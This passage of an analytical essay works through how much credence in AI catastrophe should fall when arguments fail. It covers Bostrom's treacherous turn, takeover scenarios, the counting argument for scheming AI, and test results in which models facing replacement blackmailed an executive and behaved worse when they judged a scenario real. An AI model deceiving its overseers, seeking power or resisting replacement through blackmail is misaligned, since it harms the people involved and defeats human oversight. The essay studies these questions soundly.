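So it helps to put a probability on the repair. The reader whose fallback credence is 12% may already be allowing for a one in ten chance that someone will repair the argument, which would take them back to 30%. Their credence if no repair is possible must then be 10%, because 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10 is 12. Each serious attempt at repair that fails should move them from 12% towards 10%. If repeated failures wouldn't move them at all, their 12% didn't include an allowance for a repair.

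Garfinkel did lower his own credence a great deal. When Lempel and colleagues asked how much less weight he gave the arguments than a year and a half earlier, he guessed that his probability of an existential catastrophe from a failure of AI safety had dropped by roughly a factor of ten. (That risk is narrower than the conclusion, because it leaves out deliberate misuse, for example.) He gave no starting figure, but a fall from 10% to 1% would mean losing about three and a half bits of evidence. He said he had become interested in the subject mainly because *Superintelligence* convinced him, so it makes sense that losing faith in its arguments lowered his estimate so much.

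The newer arguments only partly replaced the old one. Garfinkel found several of them more plausible, but many had been set out only in a couple of recent blog posts. He said people would be quite worried about the case for climate change if it depended on a few blog posts and one book that many readers had since moved away from. He still thought the possibility of catastrophe justified a lot of research into whether the risk was real.

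### The intuitive core

After the interview, a reader asked Garfinkel whether the old arguments had an "intuitive core" that was correct. He suggested that if people create AI systems that are broadly more powerful than they are and have different goals, people won't be able to stop them, and that it might be hard to rule out subtle but extremely important differences in goals. He thought the classic arguments and Christiano's newer ones shared this idea, but that the newer ones didn't depend on very fast progress. He also put it more simply, saying that AI systems already have safety problems, future systems will be far more powerful, and the harm they do when they fail may grow with their power.

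The reader who asked the question saw the history as normal scientific development, where people start with a vague picture and fill in the details. On this view, the early mistake was treating the picture as the whole argument. If the newer arguments keep the core and add better premises, they are closer to repairs than replacements.

Garfinkel then admitted that he was not sure anybody could turn the core into a successful, rigorous argument, and that he expected to keep feeling there was something in it even if the newer arguments also turned out to have major problems. A sceptic might use this against him, since a belief that someone would keep even if every argument for it failed might be immune to refutation. But it might also rest on good evidence that is hard to put into words.

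The doctor's worry survived a negative test because it rested on the patient's weight loss, which is much more common in people who are ill. We can check whether the core has similar support by asking what people would see if it were false. Garfinkel gave part of an answer in the interview with Lempel and colleagues. If progress is gradual and AI systems tend to hide their aims, clumsy or harmless attempts at deception should appear long before any that could destroy the world, just as children get caught lying before they become good at it. He mentioned a robotic gripper that had only appeared to be holding an object. If the core is true, such problems should also be hard to remove, so belief in it should fall if developers reliably find and fix them as systems become more powerful.

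If a dangerous AI hides its aims, good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety, but bad behaviour is also weaker evidence of danger. Suppose, for illustration, that testers would catch a dangerous kind of system misbehaving 60% of the time and a safe kind 20% of the time. Finding nothing then lowers a 30% credence in danger to 18%, and catching misbehaviour raises it to 56%. If dangerous systems hide so well that testers catch them only 25% of the time, finding nothing lowers the credence only to 28.7%, and catching misbehaviour raises it only to 35%. Someone who dismisses good behaviour because the AI may be hiding its aims, but counts bad behaviour as proof of danger, makes the core immune to evidence by using the 25% figure when a system behaves well and the 60% figure when it misbehaves.

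An expert's hunch that a claim is true is evidence for it if the expert would be less likely to have the hunch were the claim false. Mathematicians who believed the four-colour theorem after 1890 had coloured many maps and knew from experience how such problems turn out. Nobody has similar experience of superintelligent AI. Garfinkel's feeling that there is something in the core would have a Bayes factor of 1.5, a modest reason to worry, if he were 90% likely to have it when the core is true and 60% likely when it is false. If he were equally likely to have it either way, the factor would be 1 and his feeling would not be evidence.

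Garfinkel has given a reason for caution about such feelings. In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he observed that the community most concerned with existential risks tends to worry more about the ones that are harder to analyse. He thought it may be reasonable to start at around 10% on first hearing of a possible threat to human survival. If ten threats all started there and only one was real, researchers who came to understand them perfectly would lower nine to nearly zero and raise one to nearly 100%. A threat that nobody can analyse stays at 10%, so it will rank above most of the ones that people understand. That ranking is a correct response to ignorance, but it isn't evidence that has survived testing.

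The newer arguments also may not be why the people who give them believe in the risk. In a later forum discussion, one participant argued that if someone could have had the intuition behind a high estimate of catastrophe in the nineteenth century, then technical facts about today's AI can't be the reason for the estimate. Another replied that those facts may instead have changed the estimated probability that very powerful AI will arrive soon. Suppose someone has long thought that such AI would have a 50% chance of causing catastrophe. If progress raises their probability of its arriving within some period from 20% to 60%, their probability of catastrophe in that period rises from 10% to 30%, even though their view of why AI is dangerous hasn't changed. They still need separate support for the 50%, which progress in AI doesn't provide.

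### If the belief rested on trust

Many people have never examined the arguments closely and believe the conclusion because a community of specialists does. For them, one failed argument should also lower confidence in the community's other arguments. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the community is careful. A careful community's arguments hold up 70% of the time and a careless one's 30% (all these figures are invented). The reader should give any one argument a 62% chance of holding up. After one argument fails, the reader should be 63% sure that the community is careful and give its next argument a 55% chance. After a second failure, that chance drops to 47%.

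It also matters who found the flaw. If careful communities expose their own failed arguments 60% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time, then seeing a community expose its own failure raises the probability that it is careful to 84%. The chance that its next argument holds up is then 63%, slightly higher than before the failure. Several of the critics were insiders. Shah and Ngo worked on AI safety, and Garfinkel was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Their criticism weakens the arguments but reflects fairly well on the people who made them. It would be less reassuring if the community had praised its critics and then carried on as before.

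This loss of trust overlaps with the effect of seeing a famous argument fail, since both make a reader expect less of the arguments they haven't examined. A reader who has already lowered their credence because the community's best-known argument failed should lower it further only if the failure is also evidence that the community was dishonest or careless.

### Explaining a belief away

People who are suspicious of changed reasons often end up explaining why others hold the belief, as in "You only think AI is dangerous because all your friends do." Philosophers call this kind of explanation debunking. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins with an ordinary belief that isn't threatened by an explanation of its cause. White believes his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen, usually a boy's name. The memory causes the belief and is also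 a good reason for it, whereas having friends who worry about AI may cause someone to believe AI is dangerous without being much of a reason to believe it.

A debunking explanation works by showing that someone would have held the belief even if it were false. Suppose a reader tripled their odds, to reach 30%, because a researcher at a safety organisation believes the conclusion. If the organisation hires only believers, the researcher's belief has a Bayes factor of 1, and the reader should divide the odds by three and go back to 12.5%. If social pressure explains only part of the belief, so that the researcher would have been 90% likely to believe a true conclusion and 45% likely to believe a false one, the factor should have been 2, and the right figure is 22%.

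These explanations can only weaken the support for a belief, so even a complete one is no evidence that AI is safe. They also have no bearing on reasons that the reader can inspect directly. An engineer may have joined the profession to please her father, but that doesn't affect her measurements of the cables. And nearly everyone in this debate has a motive that someone could cite, so a reader who explains away one side's belief has to try the same explanation on the other's.

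The hardest case is one's own belief. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) discusses when we may discount what people tell us because we think they are biased, and as his title suggests, the question applies to us too. Someone who worries that they believe in AI risk because of the people they spend time with can go through the evidence again, but the same bias may affect the second reading. Philosophers discuss an extreme version in which a coin flip in a person's head decides which way they take the evidence to point. Some think that a person who learned this about themselves would have to give up their confidence, even if they had read the evidence correctly. Others, including White, have argued against this.

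Having friends who share a belief is a much milder problem than choosing the belief by coin flip. A believer can address it by asking someone with the opposite motive to look at the same evidence, and seeing which of the believer's reasons that person also finds convincing.

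## Worked case: the argument from a sudden jump in AI ability

Many people first came to worry about AI through an argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which relies on AI improving very suddenly. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The ability of a single AI system rises abruptly, from around human level to far above it.
2. That system gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to take control of the world.
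3. Its goals differ from the ones its developers intended, and most goals give it a reason to seek power.
4. Nobody has been able to learn from earlier failures, and nobody can now correct the system, so catastrophe is likely.

Bostrom imagines the years before the jump in a passage that also appears separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. A driverless truck crashes into traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sealed environment. It behaves well, and its behavior improves as they make it more intelligent, so they release it. But it cooperates only while it is weak, and it attacks once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

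### Why the argument needed a jump

Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) identifies three parts of the argument that depend on the jump. Without a jump, a single system is unlikely to get so far ahead that no rival can stop it. People could also learn by trial and error how to give AI the right goals. And a treacherous turn would be harder to carry out because, according to a summary in the online discussion of the essay, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people earlier and get caught.

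An online reading group examined the claim about a decisive advantage soon after the book came out. In *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), one participant compared AI to the Spanish conquerors Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases and local allies explained much of the conquerors' success. The group also considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano pointed out that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of the world's output. If it became 1,000 times more productive, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and he thought a very productive firm was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone else's. He thought a decisive advantage depended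 on "a rapid and unexpected jump in capabilities".

### Garfinkel's objections

In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel said that the standard disaster stories involve a massive jump in the ability of one system, and that it was not clear why anyone should expect such a jump. Two years later he told Lempel and colleagues that the classic arguments assume a "brain in the box" scenario. In that scenario, AI consists for years of narrow systems that barely change the world, and then, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a single system with roughly human abilities in all areas.

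*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates the "sudden emergence" of human-level AI from an "explosive aftermath", in which that AI quickly becomes much more capable. People tend to discuss these together and assume that they depend on each other, which Garfinkel thinks is a mistake. He finds it more plausible that AI would take over tasks a few at a time, while individual systems gradually became more general. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it might already be far better than people at most things, and many other powerful systems would exist too.

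Gradual progress would help because people would see changes coming, and developers would meet small versions of a safety problem before disastrous ones and could use existing AI systems to check newer ones. Garfinkel put the chance of a very large jump below 10%, a number he called "somewhat made up". He thought there was at least a one in three chance that economic and technological change would eventually become radically faster and, if it did, less than a 5% chance that the transition would take two years or less.

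He also described why other people expect a jump. Relatively few mutations separate humans from ancestors who could make only crude tools, yet humans have been to the moon. Some people think a single insight could turn weak systems into very capable ones. Others think ability depends mainly on computing power, and that developers will soon have enough to match the brain. Garfinkel had not found a thorough version of any of these arguments (he knew of nothing longer than a page on the evolutionary one), so he gave more weight to the usual pattern of gradual improvement in technology. He said a careful comparison between human evolution and AI development was most likely to raise his estimate.

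### Whether Bostrom assumed it

Søren Elverlin answered Garfinkel in two recorded talks, which he introduced in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*. He mainly objected that several arguments Garfinkel criticised are not in *Superintelligence* or in the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would improve. He also complained that a spoken interview gives no references to particular passages. Lempel directed him to Garfinkel's written versions, which Elverlin said he had dismissed early on and would now read carefully.

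Elverlin has a point, because in Bostrom's story of the trucks and drones, AI spreads through the economy over years and decades before the final system appears. Showing that AI will matter long before it reaches human level therefore doesn't refute Bostrom. Garfinkel said that, as far as he remembered, the book never directly compares the brain in a box with gradual progress. But the story still ends abruptly, and Garfinkel's objection applies to that ending. The earlier accidents come from poor judgement, and the first AI that tries to deceive people succeeds completely.

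Elverlin also raised a smaller point that has since become more important. Lempel had asked what would happen if narrow AI systems became very good at programming AI. Garfinkel answered that applied science involves many different tasks, such as designing chips and building factories, so AI wouldn't automate it all in a single year. Elverlin thought this answer was too broad and that Lempel should have pressed Garfinkel on it. Programming AI doesn't require building a factory, so it might be automated sooner and more completely than the rest of science.

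### Fast progress without a jump

Progress can be very fast without being sudden in the sense that Garfinkel doubts. Sammy Martin's *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls progress discontinuous if AI's ability, or its rate of improvement, jumps to a new level. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued that an AI with at least human ability in every relevant skill could improve itself, so progress from then on would be extremely rapid. Martin accepts this but points out that it doesn't settle how AI progresses before reaching that level. For a jump to happen, AI just below some threshold would have to be almost useless for improving AI, while AI just above it would have to be able to improve AI repeatedly.

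If AI slightly below human level can speed up research a little, progress accelerates steadily, without a jump. Human-level AI would then arrive sooner than in Bostrom's scenario, because researchers would have had AI's help for longer. Martin concludes that people who worry about AI have become less confident of a jump but have not changed their basic assumptions.

Other technologies give some idea of how common jumps are. In Martin's examples, guns improved gradually from weapons that were worse than crossbows. Powered flight arrived suddenly, partly because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons also arrived suddenly, because a chain reaction doesn't happen until every part of the design works. AI is too valuable to be neglected as flight was, so a jump would probably require AI to resemble nuclear weapons.

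AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare. It calls the arguments that human-level AI will be an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so". A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* argued that such advances are more common, having found big discontinuities in a sample of 50 technologies much more often than the 5% assumed in that discussion. One of the commenter's examples, the printing press, is probably wrong, according to a note added later.

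Very fast progress could also support some of the conclusions for which the argument needed a jump. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that in a contest between countries, the size of the gap in ability matters more than who crosses some threshold first. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, although neither project has jumped. At the faster rate, both projects also have much less time to learn from their mistakes.

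### Which parts later arguments keep

Adamczewski compares *Superintelligence* with the arguments that have become prominent since.

| Argument | Needs a jump? | Source of the danger | How bad the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Yes | Misalignment | Existential catastrophe is likely |
| Christiano and Katja Grace | No | Misalignment | Human values lose their influence, which may or may not count as existential |
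| Misuse | No | People who use AI to do harm | Rarely existential |
| War between great powers | No | AI makes war more likely | Rarely existential |
| Competition | No | Competitive pressure erodes values | Rarely existential |

A reader who has lost confidence in the top row can't just replace it with one of the bottom three, because those rarely end in extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some of the newer worries may also depend indirectly on the jump. One commenter on the essay noted that countries have a reason to race for AI partly because they expect sudden growth to benefit whoever gets there first.

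Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes two gradual paths to disaster. In one, AI makes it easier to achieve what people can measure than what they actually want. A police force can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by suppressing complaints, and a system that learns by trial and error will use whatever lowers the number. For a while, people notice such failures and correct them. Eventually society becomes too complicated for this, and human intentions no longer determine its direction. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

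On the other path, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They do well in tests because behaving well is a good way to gain influence, and society comes to depend on them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes a few automated systems fail, others fail in response, and people can't regain control. Smaller failures will come first, and people will broadly understand the danger, but preventing it may be expensive. Christiano adds that if people handle small failures well, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

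This partly answers Garfinkel, because it describes a catastrophe that happens despite warnings. (EleutherAI, a research group, has since modelled both paths in *Dynamical models of AI governability*.) But it is not clear why people wouldn't fix misaligned systems while they were still weak. In the discussion of Adamczewski's essay, the summary's writer raises this problem and suggests that the fault might be hard to fix and the system useful enough to keep anyway.

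Robin Hanson raised a different objection. He took Christiano to be describing the familiar problem of hiring someone whose interests differ from yours, and said the economics of that problem gives no reason to think it is worse when the person you hire is smarter. Christiano replied, but the exchange then trailed off, as Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues.

Christiano's paths don't require a jump, but he says that both problems are worse when progress is fast. With fast enough progress, he would expect something closer to the old picture, in which the disaster begins inside one laboratory.

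### How much the total should fall

The first step is to work out what the refutation shows. Garfinkel gives reasons to think a jump is unlikely, but doesn't show that it is impossible. If his reasons are good, they also count directly against the argument's conclusion, because gradual progress is safer.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks a jump is 50% likely and puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% with a jump and 15% without one. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 15%, or 27.5%. If Garfinkel persuades the reader that a jump is only 10% likely, the overall chance falls to 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 15%, or 17.5%. That 10-point drop is equivalent to a little under one bit of evidence.

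The 15% is the reader's fallback credence, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Chance of catastrophe without a jump | Total when a jump is 50% likely | Total when a jump is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4% |
| 5% | 22.5% | 8.5% |
| 15% | 27.5% | 17.5% |
| 30% | 35% | 31% |

Even in the top row, where gradual progress carries no risk, the total falls only by a factor of five. Garfinkel's estimate of the risk from safety failures fell by roughly a factor of ten. Either he was once much more than 50% confident of a jump, or his other objections account for part of the fall. One of these is that developers usually have to work out how to give a system the right goals before it is capable enough to be useful. Someone who accepts only his doubts about the jump shouldn't copy his tenfold reduction.

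People who never thought a jump was likely should also lower their estimates less. One commenter on Adamczewski's essay had the impression that many of those motivated by the possibility of a jump thought it less than 50% likely, but likely enough to prepare for. If a reader lowers the probability of a jump from 20% to 10% and leaves the other figures unchanged, their overall estimate of the risk falls from 20% to 17.5%.

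The next step is to consider other ways the conclusion could be true. The 15% already includes misuse, war and Christiano's paths, so adding them here would count them twice. A reader who chose 15% before hearing of Christiano's paths could reasonably raise it. If they raised it to 20%, the total after the refutation would be 22%.

This argument had been stated in more detail than any other argument for AI risk, so its failure should make a reader expect somewhat less of the others. But its fame doesn't show that it had survived much scrutiny. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that people saw how widely others accepted the classic arguments and assumed somebody had checked them thoroughly. Hanson, Katja Grace and Brian Tomasik had published objections similar to Garfinkel's, and few people seem to have noticed. The reader chose the 15% by considering a world without a jump and didn't account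 for what a well-known argument's failure suggests about the rest, so a small further reduction is fair.

When Garfinkel spoke, nobody had written a full defence of the jump, and few critics had answered the book point by point. That is a reason to stay near 10% rather than go to zero. Christiano's argument involves misalignment but no sudden jump, so it can restore some of the lost support, but only as much as its own merits justify.

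### When the work has to happen, and what it should be

The same revision has a much larger effect on what people should do. Before it, futures with a jump accounted for 20 of the reader's 27.5 points, or 73%. Afterwards they account for 4 of 17.5, or 23%. The total has fallen by about a third, but most of the remaining danger now comes from futures without a jump.

If a jump is coming, people must solve the problem beforehand, without having seen the kind of system they are trying to make safe. That favours theoretical work that doesn't depend on how present systems operate. With gradual progress, researchers can test methods on the systems they have and adjust them as the systems improve. Recording small failures and using AI to check other AI also become much more useful. Christiano's paths add work that the old argument gave little reason to do, such as finding ways to judge results that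 are hard to measure, and keeping society from depending on automated systems that could all fail together.

It doesn't follow that the work can wait. Garfinkel's own example is climate change, which people saw coming and still haven't dealt with adequately. Another commenter on Adamczewski's essay was confident that 200 years would be slow enough, but grew less sure as the period got shorter. The commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents, with political fights over every response and some countries banning research while others sped it up to find a solution.

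Later researchers may also do less than people expect. A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?* considers a 50% chance that others will later do more than a hundred times as much work on some question, which would make today's work unnecessary. Today's work then loses only about half of its expected value.

### More recent evidence

The debate about the jump has not ended. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how Christiano took over Hanson's side of the argument with Yudkowsky. MIRI's *The Problem*, published in 2025, still holds that AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to AI that far surpasses people.

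AI systems have meanwhile misbehaved in the way Garfinkel expected, seriously enough to notice but not catastrophically. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) describes tests of 16 models from several developers, each acting as an assistant in a fictional company. In scenarios where the company was about to replace the model, some models tried to blackmail the executive responsible. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

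Warnings like these are evidence for gradual progress, but Bostrom's story also had accidents before the end. If such warnings were 90% likely under gradual progress and 60% likely with a jump still to come, a reader who thought a jump 10% likely should lower that to about 7%, which takes the total from 17.5% to 16.7%. The tests also gave some support to Bostrom's worry. Claude Opus 4, one of the models tested, used blackmail far more often when it said the scenario was real than when it said the scenario was a test. A model that behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it could pass its tests and still be dangerous.

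The evidence on speed is less reassuring. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. The length of task that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This is a steady trend, not a jump, but because building AI is largely software work, it is also what one would expect to see early in Martin's fast scenario, and it makes Lempel's question about AI that programs AI a practical one.

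A reader can allow for all this by splitting the futures without a jump into fast and slow ones. The 17.5% might be made up like this:

| Kind of progress | Likelihood | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 10% | 40% | 4 points |
| Fast, no jump | 40% | 25% | 10 points |
| Slower | 50% | 7% | 3.5 points |

If the evidence on speed raises the probability of fast progress without a jump from 40% to 60%, and lowers the probability of slower progress to 30%, the total rises to about 21%. This reverses more than a third of the reader's 10-point drop after Garfinkel's objection, even though the reader still thinks a jump is only 10% likely.

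A sudden jump is still possible. People already use AI so widely that we can rule out the version in which it hardly matters until one system reaches human level. But change could still be explosive after that point, or AI could cross a threshold beyond which it can improve itself without help. In 2020 Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that if human labour became irrelevant within ten years, which would be by 2030, something "pretty jumpy" would have happened.

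## Worked case: the counting argument for deceptive AI

Bostrom's treacherous turn requires an AI system that behaves well only while it is weak. The counting argument is meant to show that ordinary training will probably produce such a system, whether or not AI ability ever jumps. The system would behave well as a strategy for gaining power later, which researchers call scheming or deceptive alignment. The argument does not cover whether this behavior would lead to catastrophe.

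*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) explains the worry with an analogy from Ajeya Cotra. A child inherits a large business and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some want to please the child, and some want control of the business for their own purposes. The last group, the schemers, will try to look exactly like those who want to help.

Suppose developers reward an AI system for collecting gold coins in a game. A system that wants the coins will score well. A system that wants to fill the world with paperclips will also score well, if it understands that it is in training and expects a good score to keep its goal intact until it can act on it. The same is true of a system that wants staples, stamps or almost anything else in the long run. Far more goals would lead a system to play well as a strategy than would lead it to play well because it wants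 the coins. According to the counting argument, training will therefore probably produce a schemer, a system that plays well as a strategy.

### Hubinger's version and Carlsmith's

Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, makes the counting argument with an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it tells him, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to stay out of hell. There is only one possible Jesus, but there are several possible Luthers, who might learn from different copies of the Bible, and an enormous number of possible Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything.

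Hubinger used the count as a first rough measure of simplicity, or how much information it takes to specify each kind of system. He also had an argument that doesn't involve counting. Early in training, a system picks up rough goals, such as moving right because the coin is usually there. Gradient descent, which improves a network through many small adjustments, could gradually correct these goals. But once the system understands its training, making its rough goals long-term would improve its score faster, because it would then work out for itself that it should act as though it had the intended goals.

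Hubinger concluded that deception is the default outcome of machine learning and the source of most existential risk from AI, but he didn't know how strongly training favours it. If the bias towards deception is 10 bits, developers might overcome it easily, but a bias of 10,000 bits might force them to redesign training altogether.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, was less confident and put the probability of scheming at about 25%. His estimate is for a system somewhat better than humans that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and has learned from long real-world tasks by standard methods. He described this as "just pulling a number from my gut".

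Carlsmith distinguished two versions of the argument. The strict version treats every individual system that scores well as equally likely to emerge from training. He doubted this, and compared it to guessing where Bob had dinner by counting restaurants. Even if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may have eaten Mexican food because he prefers it. Carlsmith was persuaded more by the "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so unless we have a reason to think it won't, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admitted that this was unprincipled, but he thought much of the case for expecting schemers rested on some form of it.

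Carlsmith also showed how a huge count can mislead. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every honest one, which is 100 bits in favour of scheming. If each step of gradient descent can halve the range of possible goals, 100 extra steps can cancel that advantage. A large training run may have more than a million.

Scheming also takes extra computation, because a schemer has to work out that it should play along before it starts the task. In Carlsmith's rough calculation, this takes 0.1% of the system's computation, while a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. He therefore guessed that the extra computation matters more than the saved parameters. Hubinger agreed that schemers are slower, but thought developers would lose too much performance if they made training favour speed.

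### Belrose and Pope's refutation

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attack both versions. They begin with a parallel argument whose conclusion is known to be false. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but has learned nothing that works on new ones. An overfitting network can give any answers to problems it hasn't seen, while a network that generalises has to compute something fairly specific, so there are far more ways to overfit than to generalise. By the logic of the counting argument, training should therefore nearly always produce a network that overfits.

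Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of ways to get all 992 right and answer the rest arbitrarily is 19,999 multiplied by itself almost 100 million times. Nearly all of these ways get most of the other problems wrong. The parallel counting argument therefore implies that the network should fail on new problems, but it learned to solve them. The argument also implies that larger networks should do worse, because they have more ways to go wrong, but wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones.

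Networks can represent the bad solutions, as Belrose and Pope show by citing an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded networks for failing on new examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on anything else. They lie close to the good networks that ordinary training finds, so training must favour the good ones for some reason that counting leaves out.

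Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because people make them so that each face is equally likely to land up. But it wrongly implies that dice often balance on a corner if we apply it to the angle at which a die comes to rest. If we apply it to whether an event will happen, it makes every event 50% likely.

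A defender might keep a restricted version of the rule, proposed by the philosopher Michael Huemer, that lets us treat possibilities as equally likely only if they concern something fundamental that explains the rest. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, we could then count goals without counting behaviours, and the parallel with overfitting would fail. Belrose and Pope reply that a goal is usually just our summary of how a system behaves, and that even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it flexibly. They imagine hospital software that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it searched harder, it would find plans that fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the room and never operating, but it wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital's managers.

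They also offer some direct evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, but a schemer must change its behaviour completely when a subtle cue shows it can escape. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less".

### What Turner still worries about

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, wrote *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) after reading a draft of the refutation. He agrees that the counting argument provides roughly no evidence, and says that undoing his update on it and similar arguments left him more optimistic. But he says he is not arguing that alignment is easy.

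His essay concerns systems that learn to predict text and then get light training from human feedback. He doesn't think making such systems larger will by itself produce a schemer. He sets aside AIs that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, a case that matters more now that companies train models to carry out long tasks.

Turner still worries that people will make AI systems into agents and give them large projects, that competition will push companies to automate economic decisions, and that governments will misuse AI. He also fears that power and wealth will concentrate in automated systems nobody understands and in the hands of their owners. None of these dangers requires a system to have a secret goal, so the failure of the counting argument doesn't change how likely they are.

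### Weighting the count

The main reply to Belrose and Pope is that they counted functions, meaning complete sets of answers, when they should have counted the ways a network could compute each function. One response to Turner points out that Hubinger and others known for counting arguments don't endorse the version that counts functions.

An invented example shows why it matters whether we count functions or settings. Suppose 100 on-off switches determine what a network does. A simple rule that fits the training data needs 20 of them in particular positions, which leaves 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ settings produce the rule. A network that memorises uses 30 switches to store the training answers and 60 to store arbitrary answers to everything else, which leaves 10 free. There are therefore 2⁶⁰ memorising functions, each produced by 2¹⁰ settings, for a total of 2⁷⁰ settings. Although memorising functions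 far outnumber the one simple rule, the rule has about 1,000 times as many settings as all of them combined. The parallel argument therefore no longer predicts overfitting once we count settings.

Scheming doesn't automatically follow from the repaired argument, though. If honest pursuit of the intended goal needs 25 switches and scheming needs only 15, because a schemer's goal can be anything, the odds favour scheming by about 1,000 to 1. Swapping the figures reverses the odds. Nobody knows the real figures, and Hubinger said in his talk that researchers don't understand well what training favours. In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one reader argued that a powerful AI will already have the machinery for planning and deception, so scheming would need few extra switches. The same reader granted that scheming takes more computation, which a count of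 switches doesn't measure.

Another reader brought up an experiment with the coin game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge during training, so the system learned to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new episodes. This suggests that training often finds the intended goal once the examples distinguish it from alternatives like going right. But a schemer gives the right answer in every example, so the examples can't distinguish it from a system with the intended goal. The system in the coin game was also far too simple to scheme.

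Choosing what to count is an old problem. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 essay, illustrates it with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a point along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint. "At random" has no definite meaning until we specify how the chord is chosen. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of the total under almost any way of counting. The essay's author replied that only a tiny share of the possible animals at least as clever as a mouse have legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still thinks counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train AI.

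In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges extends the criticism to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comparing the book's reasoning to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare for evolution to find. Evolution doesn't find proteins by drawing them at random, and developers don't create minds that way either. Developers start from human data and from earlier systems whose behaviour they can study. Barnett and colleagues complain that the book supports its claim about alien preferences with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence. These objections count against the book's near-certainty but, as Gyges accepts, careless developers could still end up with a dangerous system.

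### Taking the argument out

The parallel with overfitting defeats the strict version, which Carlsmith had already declined to rely on. The hazy version is harder to refute because it is a claim about what to believe when we know little. Someone who knew nothing about neural networks could reasonably have thought overfitting fairly likely, even though they would have turned out to be wrong. But we now know that training strongly favours some solutions over more numerous ones, so we should give a large count less weight than we once did.

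Suppose a reader's credence in scheming is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that the counting argument had doubled the odds to that level. Removing the argument halves the odds to 1 to 8, or 11.1%. If the argument had multiplied the odds by 5, removing it would leave 4.8%, and if it had multiplied them by only 1.2, removing it would leave 17.2%.

Getting from Carlsmith's 25% to Belrose and Pope's 0.1% takes a much larger update, of more than eight bits, because the odds have to fall from 1:3 to 1:999. Removing the counting argument accounts for all of that only if the argument had supplied more than eight bits. Otherwise, the rest has to come from direct evidence that training disfavours schemers, which Belrose and Pope give only briefly. The two figures also measure different probabilities, because Carlsmith's assumes an AI that pursues goals and understands its situation. If a future system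 has only a 50% chance of being like that, and wouldn't scheme otherwise, his 25% becomes 12.5%.

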